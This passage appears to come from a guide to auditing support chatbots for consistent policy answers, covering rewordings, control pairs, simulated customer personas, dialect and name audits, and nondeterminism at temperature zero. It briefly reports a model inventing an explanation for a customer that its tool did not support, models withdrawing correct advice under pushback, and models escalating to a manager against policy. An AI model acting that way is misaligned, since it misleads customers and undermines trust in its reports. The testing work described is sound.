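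The researchers also looked into why questions about several policies are harder than questions about one. They wrote 900 questions about 30 invented companies. Each question involved at least two clauses, and they split it into single-clause questions. Five models got between 2.4% and 4.2% of the single-clause questions wrong, and between 15.9% and 49.3% of the combined ones. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the shortest and longest combined questions had similar error rates. The number of clauses doesn't explain it either, because the error rate was only 1.3% when the clauses in a question had no effect on each other.

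Errors rose when one clause limited what another allowed. To test this, the shop could pair the 14-day clause with one that refunds gift-card purchases as store credit. The right answer on day 10 is then "Yes, as store credit", and a bot can easily give only half of it. Asking about a refund and a parcel's location in the same message would be a much weaker test. A policy with 29 clauses, about the average in the study, has 406 possible pairs. Customers will rarely raise most of them together, so the logs are a better way to choose pairs than a list of every combination.

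If a language model is given the policy and asked to write test questions, the questions may be too easy to reveal many errors. When Liu and colleagues tried this, two test models got only 4.0% of the questions wrong. The error rate was 31.9% on the same number of questions aimed at specific conflicts between clauses. Those questions were designed to cause errors, however, and the audit's overall rate of 17.4% is closer to what Company M's customers experienced.

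The questions also need a check for how much of the policy they cover. Koren and colleagues measure the share of a policy's rules that at least three tasks would break, since a request that breaks a rule tests it better than one that only relates to it. For the airline tasks in τ³-bench, the share was 31% with one judge model and 46% with another. For every clause it covers, a refund test should include at least one customer who qualifies and one who doesn't.

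### When the policy has no clear answer

Some items will have no answer key because the policy is incomplete or contradicts itself. The shop's policy doesn't define "opened", so it doesn't settle whether the kettle with the cut tape counts as opened. If a help page allowed 30 days for all returns but the terms allowed 14 days for opened headsets, the policy would contradict itself. The tester should mark both kinds of item and ask whoever owns the policy to decide the correct answer.

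*PersonaChatBench* has a tidy way to record such decisions. Where its source policy left a rule implicit, such as the timing of a refund, it added a sentence to the text the bot reads and marked that sentence as an addition. A general tie-break can also help. The grading guide in *EVA-Bench* (2026) lets a bot apply the more favourable of two rules if the customer is still within that rule's time limit. A company could write this into its policy so that every such customer gets the favourable rule, not just some of them. The guide also faults a bot for choosing between two conflicting dates from a customer without asking which is right, so the answer key for a message like that should be a clarifying question.

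If the policy's owner can't decide in time, the item can stay in the test without a correct answer. The tester can still measure whether the bot's answers agree, but should report the results separately from those for the clear items.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judge models that decide whether an AI agent acted safely under a written policy. They reworded the policies and counted how many verdicts changed. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of the changes were on clear cases where the policy's meaning had stayed the same, so ambiguity doesn't explain them.

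### Seven kinds of rewording

In metamorphic testing, software testers change a program's inputs in a controlled way and compare the outputs. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes tests where the output should stay the same and tests where it should change predictably. When a tester rewords a policy question, the answer should stay the same.

The method doesn't need an answer key, but without one it misses errors that the bot repeats. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which covers tasks such as question answering and judging the tone of a text, about 27% of the comparisons passed even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong.

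Each kind of rewording can also change the question by accident:

| Kind | Usually safe | Changes the question |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "send back" for "return" | "exchange" for "return" asks for something else |
| Lay terms | "money back" for "refund" | "it's no good" could mean unwanted or faulty |
| Word order | putting the question before the facts | "it arrived and I opened it 20 days ago" may date only the opening |
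| Typing errors | "retrun" for "return" | "2 days" for "20 days" |
| Irrelevant detail | what else arrived that day | "it was a gift" may bring in another clause |
| Leading question | "I can still return it, right?" | "your colleague said I could" adds a promise |
| Translation | a version that a native speaker has checked | the German *umtauschen* can mean an exchange instead of a refund |

Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the policy. Saying that an item was a gift would make no difference in a shop without a gift clause, but the tester can only know that after reading the rest of the rules. Dialect changes the wording too, but it also gives the bot information about the customer, so it is better to test it as a difference between customers.

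### Checking and discarding rewordings

Bad rewordings are common enough to make a test unreliable. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* applied 36 kinds of change to inputs for three models, in about 560,000 comparisons. On average, 18% of the comparisons appeared to fail. The researchers checked 967 of these failures by hand and found that only 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was a badly changed input. In one case, a program that adds misspellings changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?"

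Asking again doesn't expose a bad rewording, because a question whose meaning has changed should keep getting a different answer. The researchers repeated the failed comparisons until each had run ten times. Of the false alarms caused by bad inputs, 46% failed every time, compared with 21% of the real failures.

A quick human review can also miss changes in meaning. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, had a model write five rewordings for each of 200 opinion questions. One author checked the rewordings and found that about 7% needed correcting, but the published sample still includes a doubtful one. The original question asks whether higher education should be free for students, while the rewording asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who supports generous loans but not free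 tuition could answer the two differently.

Policy questions allow a stricter check because the tester already has a list of deciding facts. A reviewer who hasn't seen the original question lists the facts in the rewording and answers it from the policy. If a fact is missing, new or different, or the answer doesn't match the key, the tester fixes or discards the rewording. Weng and colleagues had three annotators check their reworded policies by comparing six aspects, including the scope, the exceptions and the default rule. Two reviewers are probably enough for a short question about a headset.

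Reviewers should check the rewordings before anyone sees the bot's answers. Otherwise they could too easily call a rewording unfair because the bot got it wrong. If they miss a bad rewording, the tester should drop it for every bot and every version of the bot, and record why.

### Control pairs, and the headset worked through

A bot that refuses every return would get the headset question right in any wording. Weng and colleagues similarly note that a judge model that ignored the policy would pass every test in which the policy's meaning stays the same. They therefore also switched between strict and lenient policies, which should change some verdicts. The equivalent for a support bot is a control, which changes one deciding fact so that the correct answer changes too.

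Here is the headset item with five valid rewordings, one invalid rewording and a control:

| Version | Customer's message | Refund due? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "My headset arrived 20 days ago. I've opened it and it works fine, but I don't want it. Can I return it for a refund?" | No |
| Lay terms | "My headset turned up 20 days ago and I took it out of the box. Nothing wrong with it, I just don't want it. Can I send it back and get my money back?" | No |
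| Word order | "Can I return a headset for a refund? It arrived 20 days ago. I've opened it and it works fine, but I don't want it." | No |
| Typing errors | "my hedset arived 20 days ago, ive opend it and it works fine but i dont want it. can i retrun it for a refund" | No |
| Irrelevant detail | "My headset arrived 20 days ago, on the same day as my new desk. I've opened it and it works fine, but I don't want it. Can I return it for a refund?" | No |
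| Leading question | "My headset arrived 20 days ago. I've opened it and it works fine, but I don't want it. I can still return it for a refund, right?" | No |
| Invalid | "I bought a headset 20 days ago, opened it, and it doesn't work for me. Can I return it for a refund?" | Unclear |
| Control | "My headset arrived 20 days ago. I haven't opened it, and I don't want it. Can I return it for a refund?" | Yes, in full |

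The invalid version sounds natural, and a language model could easily produce it, but it replaces "arrived" with "bought". If delivery took a week, the headset arrived 13 days ago and a refund is due. "Doesn't work for me" could also mean that the headset is faulty, which would bring in the one-year clause. It would be correct for a bot to ask about the delivery date or the fault, but a careless tester would record an inconsistency.

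In the control, the customer hasn't opened the headset, so the question drops "it works fine", which the customer couldn't know. Everything else stays the same. Changing 20 days to 10 would also have made the correct answer yes, but it would be a weaker control. A bot that wrongly applied the 14-day limit to everything would correctly refuse the opened headset on day 20 and accept it on day 10, so the test would miss the error. The unopened headset exposes the error because the same bot would refuse a valid return.

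The tester should give credit for a wording only when the bot also gets the control right. Under that rule, the bot that always refuses scores zero. Scoring each message separately would give it 86%, or six of the seven valid messages, because most of them are versions of the same question.

### How much rewording changed in published experiments

None of the main rewording experiments compared answers to policy questions about refunds, fees or eligibility. The opinion questions are closest in form because the models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". Alhetelah and Ahmad found that the most consistent of their five models, DeepSeek Reasoner, matched its own majority answer about 91% of the time. However, opinion questions have no correct answer to check against, and there is no policy for the model to read.

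Support tasks show a similar sensitivity to wording. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two models on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The rewordings used synonyms, different date formats, reordering, irrelevant details, paraphrases and customers who corrected themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, most steeply with the lightest changes. These percentages are consistent with 155 and 141 successes out of 160 attempts, a difference of only 14 attempts on a small set of tasks. ReliabilityBench grades task success from the final records, not from the policy answer.

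Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, worked on a larger scale. They started from 420 computer-support problems and gave 11 models four tasks: summarising cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details from a request. They also ran each prompt twice without any change, which gives a baseline for ordinary variation. Scores run up to 100:

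| What changed | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone or phrasing | 85.5 | 90.7 |
| Output format | 84.0 | 91.3 |
| Different languages for input and output | 82.1 | 90.6 |
| Whole exchange in another language | 79.2 | 89.1 |
| Order of the sections in the prompt | 76.3 | 91.2 |

Ordinary rewording lowered the average model's score by 8.8 points beyond the baseline, but lowered GPT-5.2's by only 2.6. Much of the average effect comes from small models, so a company that uses a strong model may see a much smaller drop. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), as Weng and colleagues summarise it, found that crude scoring can exaggerate how sensitive models are to wording, and that using a judge model greatly reduces this problem.

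Bogavelli and colleagues used a judge model for most tasks, but their formula works poorly for policy answers. It multiplies the share of replies whose content changed by the share of those whose quality rating also changed, and subtracts the result from 1. The hotel bot's two wrong fees could both get the same low rating, and then the change between them would not lower the score.

The wording of a company's instructions to its chatbot can affect the answers as much as the customer's wording. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) kept exam questions fixed and tried ten versions of the instruction around them. Asked who was on the $500 bill, Llama 3.1 70B chose William McKinley under one instruction and Benjamin Franklin under another. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the gap between a model's scores under its best and worst instructions ranged from 1.3 to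 15.2 percentage points. These figures exclude one instruction that produced unusually low scores with every model.

SCORE compares the answers themselves, so it can detect a switch from one wrong answer to another. Llama 3 70B gave matching answers in 72% of pairs and Llama 3.1 70B in 70.8%, although the newer model's accuracy was 6.6 points higher. These are open models from 2024 answering exam questions, so the figures are a poor guide to how consistent a current support bot will be. They are still a good reason to keep the bot's instructions unchanged while rewording the customer's questions.

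*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on translation. It adapted airline, shop and telephone-company tasks to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. On average, three models completed 62% of the tasks in English, 61% when only the conversation was in another language, and 51% when the policies, tool descriptions and database were in that language too, with Thai lowest at 45%. A bot that talks to customers in Thai but reads an English policy may therefore behave quite differently from one that reads a Thai policy. A tester should know which kind is in use. These scores also measure task success.

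Some of that decline may come from the translations. Native speakers reviewed 1,004 translated passages and found minor issues in 132 and major issues in four. A major issue was one that could change the correct action or result. The project accepted a few major issues per language because it had thousands of passages to translate. A tester with only 50 refund questions can reject every translation that has a major issue.

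In a separate analysis, the simulated customers also made critical mistakes in 21% of the English conversations and in 22% to 28% of those in other languages. Sending a checked translation straight to the bot avoids that problem, at least for questions that need only one message.

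## Asking the same question as different customers

A rewording changes one message, but customers also differ in ways that last for a whole conversation. One accepts a refusal and leaves, another wants to know which rule it comes from, and a third writes in Indian English. If all three have an opened, working headset that arrived 20 days ago, none is due a refund, and the bot should give all three that answer.

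A tester can put a name or a dialect into a fixed message and send it to the bot. A customer's manner is harder to test because it shows in how the customer reacts to the bot's replies, and nobody can write those reactions in advance. A simulated customer helps because it can respond to whatever the bot writes.

### Which differences may change the answer

The company's policy determines which customer characteristics should affect the answer. If a clause mentions a characteristic, that characteristic is a deciding fact, and the tester should change it only on purpose. The answer shouldn't depend on any other characteristic.

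| Difference between two customers | May the policy answer differ? |
|---|---|
| Membership tier | Yes, if a clause gives some members a longer window or a lower fee |
| Purchase or delivery date | Yes, if it puts them on different sides of a deadline |
| Tone | No |
| Name, and any gender or ethnicity it suggests | No |
| Dialect | No, as long as the facts are clear |
| Persistence | Only if the policy has a clause about it |

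The style of the reply can still vary. A bot may explain the 14-day rule at length to one customer and in one line to another who is in a hurry, as long as the policy answer is the same.

Names are awkward to test because they usually belong to accounts. The tester needs copies of a test account that differ only in the name, since a different order history could legitimately change the answer.

How the chatbot responds to a persistent customer is worth testing separately. In the financial-advice part of *PersonaChatBench*, one simulated client challenged a recommendation without offering new facts, and 16 of the 17 models that had first given the experts' preferred answer withdrew it. This was a single question about investments, but a support bot could similarly back down on a refund.

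Some policies do reward persistence. Suppose the shop lets its bot offer a $10 voucher to anyone who objects twice to a refusal. The number of objections is then a deciding fact, so the tester should write two test items. In one, the customer accepts the first refusal, and the correct answer is no refund and no voucher. In the other, the customer objects twice, and the correct answer is no refund and a $10 voucher. The simulated customer's instructions must specify exactly how many times to object and rule out adding new reasons, because "it hurts my ears" could turn into a claim that the headset is faulty. Within each item, polite and angry customers should get the same answer.

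If the policy allows only an unspecified "gesture of goodwill", the answer key can give a permitted range, and the tester can report how much the offers vary within it. The offers may depend on how quickly the customer explains the problem. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated complaints in which the customer revealed details gradually, in response to what the bot wrote. The models often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and they did substantially better when they had all the customer's information from the start.

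### Building the simulated customer

It is best to keep the facts and the manner in separate documents. Every simulated customer for the headset item gets the same list of facts. Each one except the neutral customer also gets a private card, which the bot never sees:

| Customer | Card |
|---|---|
| Neutral | None |
| Wants the reason | After any decision, ask which rule it rests on. Ask once more if the reply is vague. |
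| Gives up early | If the agent refuses, say "never mind" and leave. |
| Curt | Write at most ten words per message. Answer questions truthfully, but don't volunteer details. |

These cards describe what the customer does, because a model given only a label such as "impatient" might portray the customer differently in each session. The customer-service cards in *PersonaChatBench* also describe behaviour, and each changes only one trait, which makes any effect easier to explain.

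The simulator shouldn't see the policy or the answer key, because it could then steer the conversation towards the right answer. *PersonaChatBench* instructs the simulator to distinguish facts the customer knows but hasn't mentioned from facts the customer doesn't know, and never to invent details such as transactions.

The neutral customer, who serves as the baseline, has the same facts but no card, and must not make up a personality. If the bot is wrong with 10% of angry customers, the tester needs to know how often it is wrong with neutral ones to judge whether anger made a difference. The neutral customer also needs several runs, because the bot may contradict itself even when the customer stays the same, and the scoring has to separate that variation from any effect of the customer.

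Even when the facts are identical, a customer's manner affects how many of them reach the bot. In the medical part of *PersonaChatBench*, the models obtained on average 15.9 percentage points more of the patient's history from informed, forthcoming patients than from private, hurried ones. The curt headset owner might never mention having opened the box. The tester should therefore record which deciding facts the bot had when it answered, because failing to ask about the box needs a different fix from misapplying the 14-day rule.

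### Eight kinds of customer and 132 policy items

The customer-service part of *PersonaChatBench*, from October 2026, is the closest published match to this design. It tested 20 models on 132 policy items. Each item ran 11 times per model, once with each of eight personas and three times with a neutral customer, for a total of 1,452 conversations per model. The detailed comparisons cover the 14 models that have full transcripts and for which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played every customer and did all the judging.

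To complete a case, the bot had to make the required look-ups, then reach the right decision, and end the conversation as the policy prescribes, by closing the case or passing it to a manager. The results below are averages over the 14 models. A model has a clear drop if the 95% interval for its change lies entirely below zero.

| Customer | Cases completed | Change from neutral (points) | Models with a clear drop |
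|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 72.5% | | |
| Doubts own facts | 73.2% | +0.7 | 0 |
| Frustrated by a refusal | 72.1% | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cares about exact amounts | 71.8% | −0.7 | 2 |
| Wants options | 70.8% | −1.8 | 1 |
| Worries about side effects | 68.8% | −3.8 | 2 |
| Bundles several questions | 67.9% | −4.6 | 4 |
| Gives up early | 65.3% | −7.2 | 7 |
| Wants the reason | 65.1% | −7.5 | 7 |

The intervals have no correction for the number of comparisons. With 112 comparisons (eight personas for each of 14 models), chance alone would produce about three clear drops. There were 24, so at least some personas did affect completion.

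The different customers had much less effect on the models' decisions. The models made a wrong decision in 8.3% of conversations with the neutral customer and in 7.7% to 11.5% with the others. The type of customer had more effect on how conversations ended. With the neutral customer, 1.3% of conversations failed purely because of their ending, compared with 7.7% with the customer who gives up early and 9.0% with the one who wants the reason.

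In the 34 items that require a hand-off, the bot has to take a callback number and notify a manager, but the customer who gives up early says "never mind" at the refusal, before either step. With this customer, completion of these items fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. A real customer who behaved like this would miss a review that a more patient customer with the same facts would get. The drop isn't entirely the bot's fault, since it can't take a number from someone who has left, but it might lose fewer of these customers if it mentioned the manager in the same message as the refusal.

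If the customer who wants the reason keeps asking questions after the bot has solved her problem, the bot may wrongly pass her to a manager. In one item, a customer's free-returns service has disappeared from her plan. The bot's tool confirms that the removal was an error, so the bot should restore the service and close the case. With the neutral customer, 19 of the 20 models did this in all three runs. With the customer who wants the reason, all 20 restored the service, but when she then asked why it had happened, 17 passed her to a manager, which the policy allows only after a refusal. Across the 41 approval items with this rule, 31.2% of this customer's conversations ended with a manager, compared with 3.8% of the neutral customer's.

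Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the three models that closed the case. It told the customer that the removal had happened during an update, although nothing in the tool's result supported this. The conversation still counted as complete.

### What similar error rates can hide

The benchmark's decisions are mostly actions, which is one reason the 8.3% doesn't establish that customers with the same facts nearly always heard the same policy answer. The grading rules don't count a request as approved if the bot approves it in words but doesn't use the tool, and a bot that takes the right action may still misstate the rule.

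One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, also distorts the average. It made 684 of the 14 models' 1,759 wrong decisions, and without it the overall error rate falls from 8.7% to about 5.7%. It often announced a look-up but failed to write the command to run it, and it used no tool at all in 660 of its 1,452 conversations.

As with prompt robustness, changes in individual decisions can also cancel out and leave the error rates similar. If a bot got 11 of the 132 items wrong with the neutral customer and a different 11 wrong with the customer who wants the reason, its error rate would be 8.3% both times. You would have to compare the answers item by item to find the 22 decisions that changed.

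One run per persona isn't enough for that comparison. For the earlier bot that is right nine times in ten on every question, any two runs would disagree on about 24 of the 132 items even if the persona had no effect. The uncertainty in one persona's effect on one model's completion is about ±6 points. The drops for the customer who gives up early and the customer who wants the reason are credible because they recur across models. A company testing a single bot can't check for that, so it should run every persona as often as the neutral customer.

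Every persona also sent the same first message, and the other eight conversations continued from the bot's reply in the first neutral run. This removes one source of noise, but it means the test can't detect any effect of how a customer starts the conversation. Sharing the opening also lets one bad reply affect nine conversations. When Muse Glimmer's first reply contained a proper command, all 293 conversations that followed used a tool, but when it only announced an action, 310 of 431 used none.

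Finally, the researchers chose personas and policies that had made a difference in a pilot with one model. The seven-point drops therefore come from cases that are sensitive to the customer's behaviour, and would probably be smaller in ordinary chats.

### Dialects and Amazon's Rufus

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) varied the first message they sent to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They typed their questions into Amazon's mobile app. The questions came from examples Amazon had published, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean.

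A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. It applies grammatical rules from a database that 84 linguists compiled. The researchers advise against using language models for this because they tend to exaggerate dialects. They also rejected a set of paired tweets from earlier audits. The people who put those tweets into standard English had often removed swear words and contractions, so the pairs differed in politeness as well as dialect.

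Each version, including the standard English one, came in four forms: as written, in lower case, without punctuation, and with typing errors. That made 24 variants of each of the 30 questions, or 720 prompts. The researchers cleared the chat history after every query and marked by hand whether the reply was unsure or incorrect.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies to African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to standard English, and significantly more unsure replies to Indian and Singaporean English. Typing errors made the differences larger. Many of the errors came from leaving out "is", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a specific product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6% wrong (6 of 108). When the verb was missing, it got 69% wrong (25 of 36) because it searched for other products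 instead of answering.

That is a large gap, although the 36 prompts are probably only nine sentences in four forms each. A customer who typed "this headset still returnable?" could likewise get a list of headsets instead of a policy answer.

Harvey and colleagues sent each prompt only once because Rufus had "consistently produced the same response" when they had repeated prompts. They don't report how many prompts they repeated or how often. Under their framework, the number of repeats should depend on how much the answers vary, so sending each prompt once was reasonable for Rufus at the time. It would have been a mistake with New York's MyCity chatbot, which gave different replies to the same wording. A few repeats close together also can't show whether the answer will be the same next month.

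The dialect prompts also have weaknesses. The database lists 76 features for Appalachian English but only 32 for Chicano English. As a result, many Chicano English prompts were identical to the standard ones, so the lack of a significant difference for that dialect means little. Some Appalachian prompts changed so much that the researchers discarded them and generated new ones. The program also changes mainly grammar, not vocabulary. The researchers point out that their results are evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not necessarily against the people who speak it.

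Tests with real speakers gave similar results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. The bot, which ran on GPT-4o, completed 50.6% of the tasks for white Americans who speak standard English and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American English. The gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Differences between young participants from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not significant. The figures measure task completion and don't show how often the bot misstated a policy. A current bot may also do better than GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

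### Names and stated identity

A customer's name should not affect a refund, but names have affected language models' answers to other questions. Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* describes a 2024 study by Haim, Salinas and Nyarko. In one scenario, the suggested amount was $150 for a seller with a white-sounding name and $75 for a seller with a Black-sounding name.

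A newer audit in a service setting is more reassuring. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had six models answer emails to a university library. The senders' names suggested different sexes and ethnic groups, and each email stated whether the sender was a student, a professor or someone else. The researchers then looked for words in the replies that revealed the sender's group. They found no difference by ethnicity and a slight gender stereotype in one model. The sender's role affected how formal the replies were, which seems harmless. Human librarians had done worse in earlier audits, giving less complete and less courteous replies to people with African American or Arab-sounding names.

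This method detects patterns in wording. One of the questions asked for a city's population in 1963 and 1993, and a model that gave people different figures at random would pass as long as the errors didn't favour any group. To check answers about refunds, a tester would have to compare their content directly.

Other recent audits are less directly relevant. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) changes names and speaking styles in contact-centre transcripts, but it tests a program that grades human agents. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varies demographic descriptions in requests for career advice. None of these audits tested whether a refund, a fee or a customer's eligibility changes with the name on the account.

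A company could find out by sending the headset question from accounts that differ only in the customer's name. The test should use the complete bot, with its real instructions and documents. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias reduced disparities in simplified hiring tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. A name test on the model alone could similarly miss disparities that appear in the complete bot.

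### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

An apparent inconsistency can come from the simulator. If the simulated customer says the headset arrived 20 days ago in one session and 12 days ago in another, the bot should give two different answers.

Simulated customers also tend to be too helpful. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) cites a study in which 451 people took the place of τ-bench's simulated customers. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. If a simulated customer gives the delivery date and the state of the box right away, the bot doesn't have to ask for them, so it looks more consistent than it would with real customers.

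Seshadri and colleagues found that on tasks the bot had completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of the Americans in the study. On tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of them. Some of that second gap is probably luck, since tasks chosen for five failures would tend to go better in new runs anyway. Results also depend on the simulator. The same bot completed 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A tester should therefore use the same simulator when comparing two versions of a bot, and ideally repeat part of the test with another.

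In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated people contradict themselves, using a method modelled on police interrogation. They chose eight kinds of simulated person from research projects and a commercial service, and tested ten of each kind. An interviewer model asked each one ten questions about matters such as age, work and family, then 40 follow-up questions that built on earlier answers, and then the first ten again.

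Most kinds of simulated person gave stable answers within a session, when the model could still read its earlier replies, but some didn't. One person's year of birth changed from 1999 to 1944. When the researchers asked the same people the ten questions in a new session, the share of matching answers ranged from 31% to 92%, depending on the kind of person.

The researchers also tried making the models always pick the most probable token. Of the seven kinds they could test this way, five became slightly more stable and two became less so, with the lowest score falling to 15%. They shuffled the questions at the same time, which may have caused some of the changes, but removing the randomness still doesn't guarantee a stable customer.

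Several kinds of simulated people contradicted themselves less often than the 63 human participants did, but dodged more questions. One kind gave a substantive answer on only 38% of its turns, compared with 86% for the humans. If a simulated customer won't tell the bot when the headset arrived, the bot can't answer the test question.

The people in *PICON* had to improvise whole lives, while the headset's owner has to remember only a few facts. Even so, if a simulator states each of four deciding facts correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 19% of conversations will contain at least one wrong fact. The fact list should also cover questions the bot is likely to ask, such as where the customer bought the headset, and the simulator should answer "I don't know" to anything else.

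A tester can check for these faults before the main test by asking each simulated customer for its facts in several new sessions. After the test, a judge model or a person compares every message from the customer with the facts and the card. Whoever does this shouldn't know whether the bot's answer was right. If the customer changed a fact or ignored the card, the tester reruns the conversation and records that this happened.

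Reporting audit results separately for each persona is important because overall pass rates can hide differences between personas. In the customer-service part of *PersonaChatBench*, between 92.6% and 95.6% of each model's conversations passed. But the auditor rejected 14.4% of conversations with the customer who bundles questions, compared with 0.5% of those with the neutral customer. The completion scores include the rejected conversations, so part of the 4.6-point drop for the customer who bundles questions may come from the simulator rather than the models.

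Auditors also make mistakes. In the financial-advice part, GPT-6 Luna audited conversations in which it had also played the customer. It rejected 376 conversations with a client who was supposed to be new to finance. In 336 of them, it flagged only the opening message, which was the same for every client and often used expert language. That was the test designers' mistake, not the simulator's. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged this problem only three times in total when it audited conversations for two other models. A person should therefore read a sample of the conversations, including some that the auditor passed.

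## Asking the same question again, at once and weeks later

Simulated customers vary from one conversation to the next, but a tester can avoid that variation by sending the bot the same message, such as the headset question, in a new session each time. If the answers differ when nothing has changed, the difference is called repeat noise. If the bot refuses the refund every time today and grants it every time next month, the cause is more likely to be drift, meaning that the model, the prompt or the documents have changed.

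### Sampling and temperature

One cause of repeat noise is the random draw of each token. The model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature, T:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with a support agent handling a refund dispute. They treat each of its four possible next steps as a single token, with invented scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

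| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate to a human | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent would do something other than look up the order for more than a third of customers with this request. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so the software normally takes the token with the highest score instead, and this agent would look up the order every time.

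That removes the deliberate randomness but doesn't make the answer right. If the reply about the kettle had a 60% chance of starting with "Unfortunately", every customer now gets a reply that starts that way.

### What still varies at temperature zero

Hosted models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. The main reason, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, is that batch size varies. A model's server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and that order can affect the total because computers round as they add. For example, on an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

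The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with ones whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were the same.

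Both birthplaces are acceptable, and most differences like this probably wouldn't change a policy answer. Rounding errors are tiny, so they can only change the choice when two tokens have nearly equal scores. The answer to a refund question could change if "Yes" and "No" are almost tied, or if a single token differs in the reasoning before the answer.

The lab's fix made a test job on a smaller model take 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later cut the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) argues that the approach works poorly on real servers, because one request that needs repeatable output forces its whole batch through the slower routines. In its test, throughput fell by 56%. A company that rents its model through an ordinary hosted service can't install these routines.

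Like batching, reusing earlier calculations can change a chatbot's answers. Servers save time by keeping their calculations for recently processed text and reusing them when another request starts with the same text. A support bot sends the same long instructions in every session, so this would apply to most of its requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect on small open models at temperature zero, with one request at a time so that batch size couldn't vary. Repeated runs without reuse matched exactly in all ten configurations. Turning reuse on changed the output of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 37.4% of 80 multi-step tasks, and in 82.5% when the model was in a compressed format. On school maths problems, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

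When a model does hidden reasoning before it replies, small differences between sessions are more likely to grow. If it counts the kettle's 30 days from delivery in one session and from the order date in another, its replies will probably conflict.

### Changed documents, updated models and stored memory

Answers can also vary for reasons outside the model, which no temperature setting affects. If someone edits a help page or rebuilds the search index, the chatbot may retrieve a different clause for the same question. An account tool may return a new order status, or time out.

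A provider can also change the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a hosted model's weights, safety policies and servers can all change while the company's software keeps calling the same address. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 hosted models from ten providers over more than four months, and describes undisclosed changes as "pervasive". At one provider, Fireworks, the checks detected nine changes across 14 hosted models, or about 2.2 per model per year. The checks tracked the probabilities of single tokens, a method so sensitive that the changes it detects may not affect any customer's answer. Still, the model a company tested may not be the one its customers get, as *Silent Updates* (2026) also describes.

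Some bots store notes about a customer and add them to the next conversation. If a tester repeats a question from one account, the bot may then read its earlier answer and copy it, which would make it look more consistent than it is for new customers. A note that the customer complained last time could instead make it look less consistent.

### Blocks and a schedule

To measure repeat noise and drift separately, the tester asks in blocks and then repeats the blocks:

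1. Start every question in a new session, from a test account with its original records and no stored memory. A refund left over from an earlier run could change the correct answer.
2. Save the full reply with the date and time, the model version that the provider reports, the temperature and reasoning settings, the bot's instructions, the version of the document collection, the passages that retrieval supplied, and the result of every tool call.
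3. Ask each test item several times within a few minutes, mixing the items so that a brief server problem doesn't affect only one of them. This is one block, and it measures repeat noise.
4. Send the same messages again on a schedule, such as every week, and just before and after any planned change. Differences between blocks can reveal drift.

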